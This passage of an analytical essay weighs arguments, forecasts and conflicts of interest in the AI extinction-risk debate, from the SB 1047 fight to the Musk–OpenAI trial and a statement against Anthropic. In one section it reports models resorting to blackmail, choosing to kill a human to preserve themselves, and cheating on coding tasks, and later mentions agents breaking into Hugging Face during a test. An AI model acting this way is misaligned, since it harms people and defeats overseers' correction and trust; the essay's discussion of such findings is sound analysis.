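The funder can take a 12% risk seriously without deciding who is right about the speed. As with the railway, the funder needs to check the conditional claims instead, which here are the 20% and the 10%.

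The two sides agree less about what to do. If the jump is sudden, researchers need a solution that works before anyone builds the dangerous system. If it is gradual, they can learn from weaker systems, and the hardest part may be getting rival companies to slow down together. "AI safety is a priority" is broad enough to cover both programmes, so it is no great coincidence that both sides agree on it. They may not even have the same danger in mind. *Varieties of doom* criticises "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for a person's estimate of the risk, for combining several concepts.

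### No standard argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge more forcefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and aims to automate all work. They would lose business if governments restricted AI development, so they have a stake in the opposite conclusion. They write that they want to answer their critics but have "no standard argument to respond to", so they respond to the closest thing they can find, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

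Erdil has contrasted this with economics, where people who oppose tariffs mostly give the same few reasons. But economists have had centuries of trade to study, and we should expect a young field with much less evidence to have more theories.

The blogger 1a3orn similarly argues in an essay that having many arguments for AI doom is not a merit. In an exchange reproduced in *But have they engaged with the arguments*, 1a3orn adds that natural selection among belief systems would produce a system with this structure "regardless of the intentions of the people inside it". When a critic answers one argument, members can always point to another, so the system survives even if they are all sincere.

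Selection can also affect who hears the whole argument. Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a four-step argument, and at each step half of those still listening are unconvinced and lose interest. About 62 will reach the end, and all of them will accept the conclusion. A newcomer who consults only people who know the whole argument will find that they all agree, although 94% of the original listeners were unconvinced.

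The best reply to Barnett and colleagues is that most of the arguments share a core. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) put together a standard version of the argument from many conversations and some reading, to look for flaws in it. In this version, superhuman AI systems would probably pursue goals, those goals would probably be bad for people, and the future would therefore go badly. Yudkowsky and Christiano can both accept this argument while disagreeing about how long it would take for things to go badly.

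If the arguments share a core assumption, their variety is less suspicious, but it also adds less support. Their common conclusion would come from that assumption, just as the common result of Levins's models comes from what they share. A sceptic could then ask for evidence that advanced AI will pursue goals its makers didn't intend, rather than refute all six arguments.

### Can anyone test it?

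Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares have almost no such evidence. They argue that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. They also argue that it most naturally predicts that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever do.

These two complaints conflict, because a theory that makes no predictions about present systems can't have made a false one. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the theory failed on its natural reading and that its defenders then retreated to a vaguer one. That would be a fair criticism of those defenders, but somebody else might still be able to state the worry in a testable form.

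The behaviour of existing systems suggests that somebody could. In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour that they say fit their theory. Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, resorted to blackmail. In a hypothetical scenario constructed by Anthropic, several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and distinctly human, whereas the theory predicts alien motives.

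But the worry doesn't depend on that distinction. Someone who expects capable AIs to protect themselves in order to reach some other goal could predict how often models will do so in scenarios like Anthropic's, and the prediction could turn out wrong. So researchers can test at least part of the worry on existing systems. The cases are weaker evidence about extinction. Barnett and colleagues name reward hacking, in which an AI games its scoring, as one of the more plausible future risks, so the cheating fits their view too.

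### The sceptics disagree with one another too

People who doubt that AI will cause extinction have no standard argument either. Some expect alignment, giving AI the goals its makers intend, to be easy. Others think alignment may be hard but expect control to be easy, because people can restrict what an AI is able to do, whatever its goals. The two groups disagree about how hard alignment is but agree that the danger is small.

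*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) gives a rough count of the arguments on each side. It used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, and grouped those about extinction by the mechanism each relied on. The optimists' 101 arguments used 38 mechanisms, and the pessimists' 115 used 32. The most common pessimistic mechanism, a superintelligence with goals that leave no place for humans, came up 14 times. The most common optimistic one, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, came up 10 times.

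Some of the optimists' explanations conflict. Four speakers expected people to stay in control of AI and be able to unplug it, while three expected AIs with interests of their own to leave humanity alone or protect it. Optimists and pessimists also suspected each other's motives. Six pessimists blamed complacency about AI, including motivated cognition among researchers, and one optimist attributed the fear of AI to status anxiety among clever men.

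Sceptics can reply that they don't need a unified argument, since engineers normally make a technology safe by releasing it, watching it fail and fixing it. Barnett and colleagues give cars, planes and electricity as examples. Pessimists answer that we may not be able to recover from a superintelligence's first serious failure. The two sides disagree about the facts here, and the variety of each side's arguments doesn't help to settle who is right. A reader who trusts the pessimists less because their reasons differ should trust the sceptics less by about the same amount.

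### Which premises divide them

The first version of the podcast study sorted premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral types. A revision in September 2026 separates forecasts from present facts and calls moral premises evaluative. For instance, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. He relied on the factual premise that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely and on the forecast that AI systems will eventually modify themselves.

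Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic argument about extinction with each pessimistic one and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They called a disagreement a root if it would remain even after the speakers settled all their other disagreements. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, had three root disagreements. One was about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If they agreed on that, four further disagreements would disappear.

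| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% |
| Factual (about the present) | 39% | 19% |
| Evaluative | 17% | 11% |
| Definitional | 5% | 4% |

So the two sides mostly share their values and much of their view of the present. They disagree about what AI will do and why, which is encouraging, because evidence can eventually settle such questions. Until it does, nobody can check the answers, so wishful thinking could influence these premises most easily.

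The study can't show whether that happens. For 76% of the conclusions in the whole collection, which covers extinction and other topics, the argument had at least one unstated premise. The language models supplied these premises on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. A speaker who started with the conclusion and reasoned backwards would therefore appear more logical than they were. Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why people argue as they do.

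They also compared only opponents. They could test Ngo's warning by running the same program on allies, with 5,565 pairs from the 106 pessimistic conclusions about extinction and 3,741 from the 87 optimistic ones. If one side's premises contradicted each other far more often than the other's, that would be a better reason for suspicion than the number of arguments.

### Eight weeks of argument

If people's stated premises drive their conclusions, a long discussion of those premises should sometimes change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The sceptics were two experts in the field and nine superforecasters,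 people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

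| | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change owed little to the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

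The organisers also asked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's estimates. They and the participants came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organisation that assesses AI systems for catastrophic risk, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

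The 5% is an average over the possible answers, so it can hide large changes in the gap between experts that cancel out. It therefore doesn't show that stated premises account for 5% of the disagreement and something less respectable accounts for the rest. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think there is an even chance that AI will fail some safety test in 2030. If it fails, they will move to 35% and 1.8%. If it passes, they will move to 5% and 0.2%. The gap will be either 33.2 points or 4.8, which averages 19, the same as today. The test matters enormously to the worried expert, but it scores zero on this measure. As long as the two give failure the same probability, no test can be expected to narrow the gap between them.

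Much of the gap came from premises that no event before 2030 could settle. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the medians were 88% and 90%). The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

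One result does suggest that something besides the arguments influenced participants' views. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, but they also mention deference to the group and list motivated cognition among the possible influences on such beliefs. The study can't separate these explanations, because someone with a firm and honest view of how fast the world changes would have moved as little as someone protecting a conclusion.

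Lewis's check, performance on related questions, gives a little more evidence. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the AI experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Both groups predicted too late a date, but the experts, who were more worried about extinction, were closer. This is only one question, and being good at predicting capabilities doesn't make someone good at predicting catastrophe.

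The participants' conditional forecasts will allow a better check. In 2023 they estimated how likely METR or a similar group was to find those dangerous abilities, and what they would believe about the risk if it did. Together with their overall estimates, these answers imply what they should believe if it didn't. A sceptic who said they would become more worried after such a finding, but then gives a reason not to, will have shown that a lack of evidence was never what kept their estimate low. A worried expert who stays at 20% if there is no such finding by 2030 will likewise have shown that their estimate didn't depend on that evidence.

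Their recommendations may differ less than their estimates. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". That is right for modest precautions, such as testing AI systems before release, which would be justified at either figure. But a decades-long ban on advanced AI might be justified at 25% and not at 1%.

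## Experts with money in AI advising on its regulation

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required modest precautions of this kind. It would have imposed extra safety checks on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). Developers would also have needed a way to shut such a model down, and could have been liable for some disasters it caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Many of the people who argued over it had money or jobs at stake.

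### Five objections to one bill

The bill's opponents described AI in very different ways. Meta opposed it, and that April its head, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that nothing AI companies were working on for the next year was "really in the ballpark" of threatening humanity's existence, as the journalist Garrison Lovely reports in The Obsolete Newsletter. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, thought AI was too important for a state to regulate. He argued in a letter for OpenAI (2024) that AI's effects on national security called for federal rules, which would also help the United States stay ahead of China.

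Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was "a particularly forceful voice" against the bill, according to *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Casado and the congresswoman Zoe Lofgren as saying that the evidence of danger was too thin. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected mainly to what the bill would do to people who share AI models freely.

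| Opponent | Reason given | Known stake |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | The next year's models will not threaten humanity | Controls Meta, which builds AI models |
| Jason Kwon | AI matters so much to national security that the federal government should regulate it | OpenAI executive |
| Martin Casado | Nobody knows what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems | Partner in a firm that invests in AI companies |
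| Fei-Fei Li | Liability and shutdown rules would discourage developers from sharing models | Founder of an AI company |
| Zoe Lofgren | There is little scientific evidence of mass casualties, and companies might leave California | Represents part of Silicon Valley |

Zuckerberg and Kwon don't necessarily contradict each other, because Zuckerberg was talking about a single year, and AI could be harmless in 2025 and still decide wars in 2035. Kwon didn't deny the danger either. Kwon's letter mentioned chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and said that federal agencies had more expertise in handling them.

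The five experts' shared opposition to the bill is also no great coincidence. One bad provision is enough reason to reject a bill, so honest people with different beliefs will often oppose the same one. They didn't agree on an alternative. OpenAI asked for federal rules, Li wanted much more public investment in AI research, and Casado would have kept existing regulation until researchers understood the added risks. The minister has reason to be wary of advisers with stakes like these, but their agreement is little further reason for suspicion.

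A more useful test is whether each person's reason fits the rest of their advice. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, replied that OpenAI's letter opposing it "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). If OpenAI objected only to a state making the rules, it should have welcomed the same rules from Congress. The letter endorsed three federal bills, which would have supported a government safety institute, access to research computing and AI education, but none would have placed duties like SB 1047's on developers.

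Li's stake was harder for readers to see. Fortune (2024) reported in May that Li was building a company with money from investors including Andreessen Horowitz. Three months later the magazine published *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), in which Li argued that developers cannot predict every use of their models, and that a compulsory "kill switch" would make people reluctant to build on software that might disappear. The author note called Li a computer scientist and didn't mention the company.

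Readers should have known about Li's company, World Labs, but it may not have been her reason for opposing the bill. World Labs initially raised $230 million, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*, so it could not have afforded many models above the bill's $100 million threshold. The bill probably mattered more to larger companies in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested. Li's worry about students and academics who rely on shared models also fits her long career at a university.

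### Supporters had stakes too

One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a charity that raises money to reduce the risks of AI and would find it harder to do so if people stopped worrying about them. One of the center's major funders was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, so it isn't obvious which way his money would bias anyone.

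The charity's director, Dan Hendrycks, had a more direct conflict of interest as a co-founder of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and might have gained customers from the bill. After critics pointed this out, Hendrycks gave up the stake in the company and kept supporting the bill. This suggests that the shares weren't the reason for the support, although Hendrycks's reputation and earlier public commitments may still have influenced it.

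Companies can benefit from rules that burden their rivals more. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic already had a written safety policy, so it would have spent less to comply with a legal requirement to have one than a company starting from nothing. But the bill would also have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits. Elon Musk, who owned the rival AI company xAI, also supported the bill.

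Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who defended the bill in Fortune (2024), is a better source for readers worried about experts' financial interests. Lovely cites him as an expert with special insight into AI but no vested interest in making its risks sound large or small.

Advice should count for more when it goes against the adviser's financial interest, as it did when the smokers' own expert hurt their case in Quebec. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, criticised the company for opposing SB 1047. When Kokotajlo left, he had refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth, so it is hard to explain his refusal by a wish for money. OpenAI later said that former employees could keep their shares.

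Warnings from people who still work at AI companies are more ambiguous. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI could kill humanity, and put the chance of this within a decade above 10% (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*). A statement like that could lead to regulation and reduce the value of the company's shares. It could also make the company's products sound powerful, and Axios notes that some critics hear such warnings as "fear-based marketing". Unless people agree in advance on which statements would help the company, they can't judge a speaker's sincerity by whether a statement seems to go against the company's interests.

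### Two opposite lessons from tobacco

Both sides accuse AI companies of behaving like cigarette makers. An early, cautious version of the comparison, from 2018, defined politicised scepticism as doubt expressed publicly for some purpose other than understanding the subject. It found only hints of this in debates on superintelligent AI, and allowed that the sceptics might be right. But it warned that AI could be a harder case than tobacco. Cigarette companies didn't rely on tobacco farmers to find out whether smoking caused cancer, whereas the people who understand AI best are often the people building it.

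Casper and colleagues argue that industries facing regulation have repeatedly denied a risk and then delayed action by asking for more evidence, and they warn that the same could happen with AI. They invite readers to guess which of three quotations came from the AI debate. One is from a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from the letter by Lofgren and colleagues against SB 1047. The quotations sound alike, but asking for more evidence is sometimes right, and the similarity can't show whether it was right in 2024.

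Their evidence about undisclosed interests is stronger. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by seventeen researchers, said that policies involving a major commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had ties to companies that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies, including Li's. In October 2024 the researchers added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying what these were. Still, Casper and colleagues list no such ties for the other twelve, who signed the same article. They also caution against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single group.

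In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts cigarette companies, which asked for more research into current harms, with AI companies, which talk about future catastrophes. Kayser-Bril argues that this talk distracts politicians from discrimination and deepfakes, and gives the impression that only the companies can control what they have made. In March 2023 some executives, including Musk, called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused.

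Casper and colleagues suspect companies of playing down future risks to avoid regulation, while Kayser-Bril suspects them of playing up those risks for the same purpose. Both recommend stricter regulation, and by the standard this debate applies to others, their agreement also deserves scrutiny. Their premises are compatible if they describe different companies, or the same companies at different times. But nobody can treat an executive's statements as a sign of bad faith regardless of whether they play the risks up or down.

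Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that an executive speaks only from self-interest. Suppose also that self-interested executives dismiss the danger 70% of the time and warn about it 30% of the time, while honest ones do each half the time. If the executive dismisses the danger, the probability of self-interest rises:

0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58

If the executive warns about it instead, the probability has to fall, here to about 0.38. A reader who would become more suspicious after either statement has made a mistake, because they could have raised their estimate before the executive spoke.

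The public record fits Casper and colleagues' account better, at least for the largest companies. Lovely reviewed what the leaders of big technology firms had said by the end of 2024 and found that Musk was the only current leader to say explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but by late 2023 he no longer expected extinction. Lovely thinks fear of regulation was an important influence, but accepts that some executives may really have changed their minds.

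Kayser-Bril's account fits 2023 better than 2026. In September 2023, the head of the European Commission repeated the companies' warnings and praised their voluntary rules. But when Anthropic insiders spoke of extinction in 2026, members of Congress called for new regulation, and Axios described the companies as being in "full panic" about public opinion. If the warnings were meant to avoid regulation, they were no longer working by then.

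Neither account has evidence like the tobacco lawyers' memos. Kayser-Bril suggests that executives noticed how useful the warnings were and then promoted them, but infers this mostly from timing.

### How much of the research has ties to industry

Barnes and Bero found that authors' ties to the tobacco industry predicted what their reviews concluded about passive smoking. To test the comparison with AI properly, researchers would need to check whether authors' ties to the AI industry predict what their papers conclude about AI risk. The available studies instead measure how common those ties are and which papers get attention.

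In the most detailed study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Articles with a tie recent enough to disclose | 49% |
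| Articles in which a reader could find a tie | 20% |
| Articles declaring no competing interests that had a tie | 42% of 227 |
| Academic editors with a tie | 34% of 80 |

The true figures may be higher. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. However, they define a tie broadly. A scientist who once wrote a paper with a Google employee counts as having one, even if the scientist received no money and now studies Facebook.

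Articles with industry ties received about twice as much attention as other articles, both in policy documents and in academic citations. They were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame its users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't show that the companies caused it, and they didn't measure whether articles with ties were more favorable to the companies.

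In AI research, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) similarly finds that papers funded by large technology companies receive more citations and draw on a more insular set of work. It did not measure whether the funding changed anyone's view of regulation. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they examined had at some point worked for or accepted money from a big technology company.

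These figures support the usual defence of consulting experts with stakes, that a government that excluded them would have few experts left. Only 21% of the 1,210 people who wrote the social media articles had a tie, but those who had written six or more almost always did. The people who know the most advanced AI systems best probably have ties too, because outsiders have limited access to those systems. Axios points out that company staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them.

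But the defence works better for some questions than for others. As with the Denver police's bullets, a government may need a company's engineers to explain what a model can do, but not to decide how much risk the public should accept. It also doesn't need them to decide whether a state or the federal government should make the rules. And the figures don't prove that the best researchers all need industry ties, because companies may make some researchers the leading experts by giving them data that nobody else has.

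### What witnesses have to disclose

Lawmakers can at least ask these experts about their stakes. The US House of Representatives requires witnesses who don't represent a government to complete a "Truth in Testimony" form. *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Ramzanali, 2025) is an example from the Committee on Energy and Commerce. On this form, witnesses provide a CV and list any federal grants or contracts, or payments from foreign governments, related to the subject of the hearing. They also state whether they are fiduciaries, such as directors, officers or advisers, of an organisation with an interest in that subject.

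The form has no question about shareholdings. An engineer with $10 million of shares in an AI company, but no fiduciary role there, could truthfully answer no to every question. The form also has no question about private American money, so a researcher whose salary comes from a technology company or a philanthropist worried about AI doesn't have to mention it. The question about fiduciary roles covers only current ones.

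Witnesses can disclose more about their ties to AI companies than they are required to. In testimony published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Helen Toner told a House subcommittee in her opening paragraph that she had served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She said the government needed both to protect American AI companies' trade secrets and to monitor what those companies were building.

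A better form for witnesses would ask about any investment that the proposed law could affect, and about who pays for their work. Asking only about shares in the witness's own company would not be enough. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*, but the committee asked him in May 2026 about investments in other companies, whose value might rise if OpenAI did business with them.

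Courts can go further because lawyers can question witnesses about money. Lawyers did so the same month in Oakland, where a jury heard Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose as a charity. The Mendocino Voice (2026) and *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported what Musk's experts earned. Local News Matters covered OpenAI's witnesses but did not report its experts' fees.

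| Witness | Called by | Pay or stake | Testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Schizer, law professor | Musk | $1,500 an hour, about $300,000 to $375,000 so far | OpenAI had departed from normal nonprofit practice |
| Stuart Russell, computer scientist | Musk | $5,000 an hour | The race to build human-level AI is itself a danger |
| Daniel Hemel, law professor | OpenAI | Not reported | 92 of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries |
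| John Coates, law professor | OpenAI | Not reported | Schizer was repeatedly wrong |
| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI employee | OpenAI | Equity worth over $10 million | OpenAI was deeply committed to safety |

Schizer's fee attracted attention, but it was less than 4% of the value of Achiam's equity, the largest stake in the table. Russell would have to testify for 2,000 hours to earn $10 million. An outsider comparing only expert fees would have missed Achiam's equity. Achiam may still have been completely sincere, and had told Musk in 2018 that a race to build such an AI would be unsafe.

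Schizer's testimony was also conditional, which is the easiest kind for a paid expert to defend. Musk's lawyers described events they hoped to prove, and Schizer said whether a nonprofit board should have accepted them if they happened.

Before the trial, Musk's lawyers asked the judge to limit OpenAI to one expert on nonprofits, arguing that several would repeat one another. OpenAI's lawyers answered that each had a different perspective (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026)). Musk's lawyers had a fair objection, because OpenAI had picked all of the experts, just as the cigarette companies picked their historians.

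In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in control (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). Outside the jury's hearing, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, remarked that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, since Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that the trial was not about that. Russell was Musk's only expert on AI technology, and eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that his testimony did not answer the central legal question.

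### One rulebook or fewer rules

OpenAI's argument for federal rules has since become a national dispute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes how the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, has campaigned for a single national standard.

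The association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, because he assumed that companies would adopt AI faster. If the effect on revenue were half as large, the total would be about $320 billion. The estimate covers only the federal budget, so it can't show whether state laws prevent enough harm to be worth their cost.

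Wagener's premise is that state laws slow AI down. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard" partly to maintain American leadership in AI. Others doubt that the harms are real. Casper and colleagues report that Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford research centre, called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". These premises are compatible, and each gives some reason to override state laws.

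Asking whether a person would accept a national rule as strict as the strictest state's would help show whether they want uniform rules or weaker ones. Someone who mainly objects to having fifty different sets of rules should at least be tempted to accept, while someone who mainly wants less regulation would prefer to keep the fifty sets or have no rules at all.

Congress may soon put a version of this question to the industry. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would override state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, which would set minimum federal rules and let states keep stricter ones. A company could honestly oppose that version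 because rules would still differ between states, so its attitude to a single strict standard would be better evidence of its motives.

Experts can also honestly reach "do not regulate yet" from different premises. If AI is weak, rules are unnecessary. If it is powerful and China is close behind, rules could let China overtake the United States. If nobody knows, waiting may prevent a serious mistake. But whether these premises support waiting depends on the rule. Casper and colleagues distinguish limits on what developers can build from requirements about how they work, such as registering large models, assessing risks and reporting accidents. A lack of evidence may justify postponing the limits, but it is a reason to introduce the other requirements, because they would produce evidence.

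The China premise doesn't clearly favour waiting either. Toner, like Kwon, regards AI as critical to national security, and concludes that the government should monitor what the companies build. Reporting rules would end the country's lead only if they slowed the companies considerably. Casper and colleagues are probably too quick to call the burden of such rules negligible, since a company may reasonably fear that its reports will lead to lawsuits or stricter laws. But that fear is a different reason for waiting than a lack of evidence, and an adviser who has it should say so.

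People who asked for evidence in 2024 can now say how much would be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. By September, even Senator Ted Cruz, whom Axios calls one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China, was saying AI needed guardrails. An adviser could still think the break-in is weak evidence about the risk of mass casualties. But if that adviser recommended waiting for evidence in 2024 and still does, a minister should ask what finding would change the recommendation and write down the answer.

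## Joint statements by people who disagree about AI

People who write or sign a text together usually know about their disagreements, whereas the minister had to discover that the two economists' forecasts conflicted. Two joint texts about AI, one condemning a company and the other setting out policies, brought together people with very different expectations.

### A verdict on Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading in a sale that raised more than $81 billion. The Center for AI Safety organised it. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the charity's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

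The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They also say the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urge people to oppose what they call a "reckless attempt to amass power" for the sake of "the greater good".

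Dan Hendrycks, the charity's director, said that the signers "disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026). Three of them show the range of views. Nate Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title gives its view of superintelligence. Pinker accepts that AI has real dangers but called most of the doomsday scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He returned to the argument in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), five days after the statement appeared. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement of accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible.

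Soares and Pinker can't both be right about extinction, but they don't need to settle that to sign a joint statement. Anyone can check whether a company's conduct matches its warnings without knowing whether the warnings are true. Calling a company "reckless" also requires less agreement than it seems to, because recklessness depends on what the person taking the risk believes. Someone who fires a gun they think is loaded is reckless even if it turns out to be empty. Pinker can therefore think that Anthropic is reckless if it believes its own warnings and is misleading the public if it doesn't.

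### Anthropic's defence

In February 2026, Anthropic had already dropped its commitments to pause development on its own if necessary. Its explanation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Someone who believes this can take part in the race while sincerely fearing it.

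Whether that is a good reason depends on what joining does to the race. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance if a careless company builds superintelligence first, and a 20% chance if Anthropic does. If joining gives Anthropic an even chance of being first, the overall risk falls from 30% to 25%. But Anthropic's presence may also make everyone hurry. If that adds 6 percentage points whoever wins, the risk becomes

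0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.31

and the world would have been slightly safer without Anthropic. The signers' main charge therefore depends partly on how much the company speeds up its rivals. Accelerationists can hardly object to that effect, since they want AI sooner.

Soares makes a more careful version of the charge in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). Soares is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but argues that a company that chooses to do so has an even greater duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that led to the choice. Pinker could accept this argument without fearing extinction, and Anthropic can't answer it just by pointing to its rivals.

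The charge about safety pledges is well supported, except for the word "quietly". Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic took back a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, but also notes that the new policy states more explicitly than before that the company will keep pace with its rivals.

### Words that suit everyone

The phrase "self-serving regulation" could cover opposite complaints. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. Safety campaigners could call such a bill self-serving because it is too weak. An accelerationist would more likely object to rules strict enough to hold back smaller competitors. If Congress asked both sides for a better bill,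 they would probably propose opposite changes, so their agreement on this point may be what Mongin calls spurious unanimity.

"Not a safe AI company" is also easy to misread as a comparison. The statement's introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but objects that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. Tegmark founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not to Anthropic. An investor who sold Anthropic shares to buy into one of those three would not have made AI development safer by the institute's standards.

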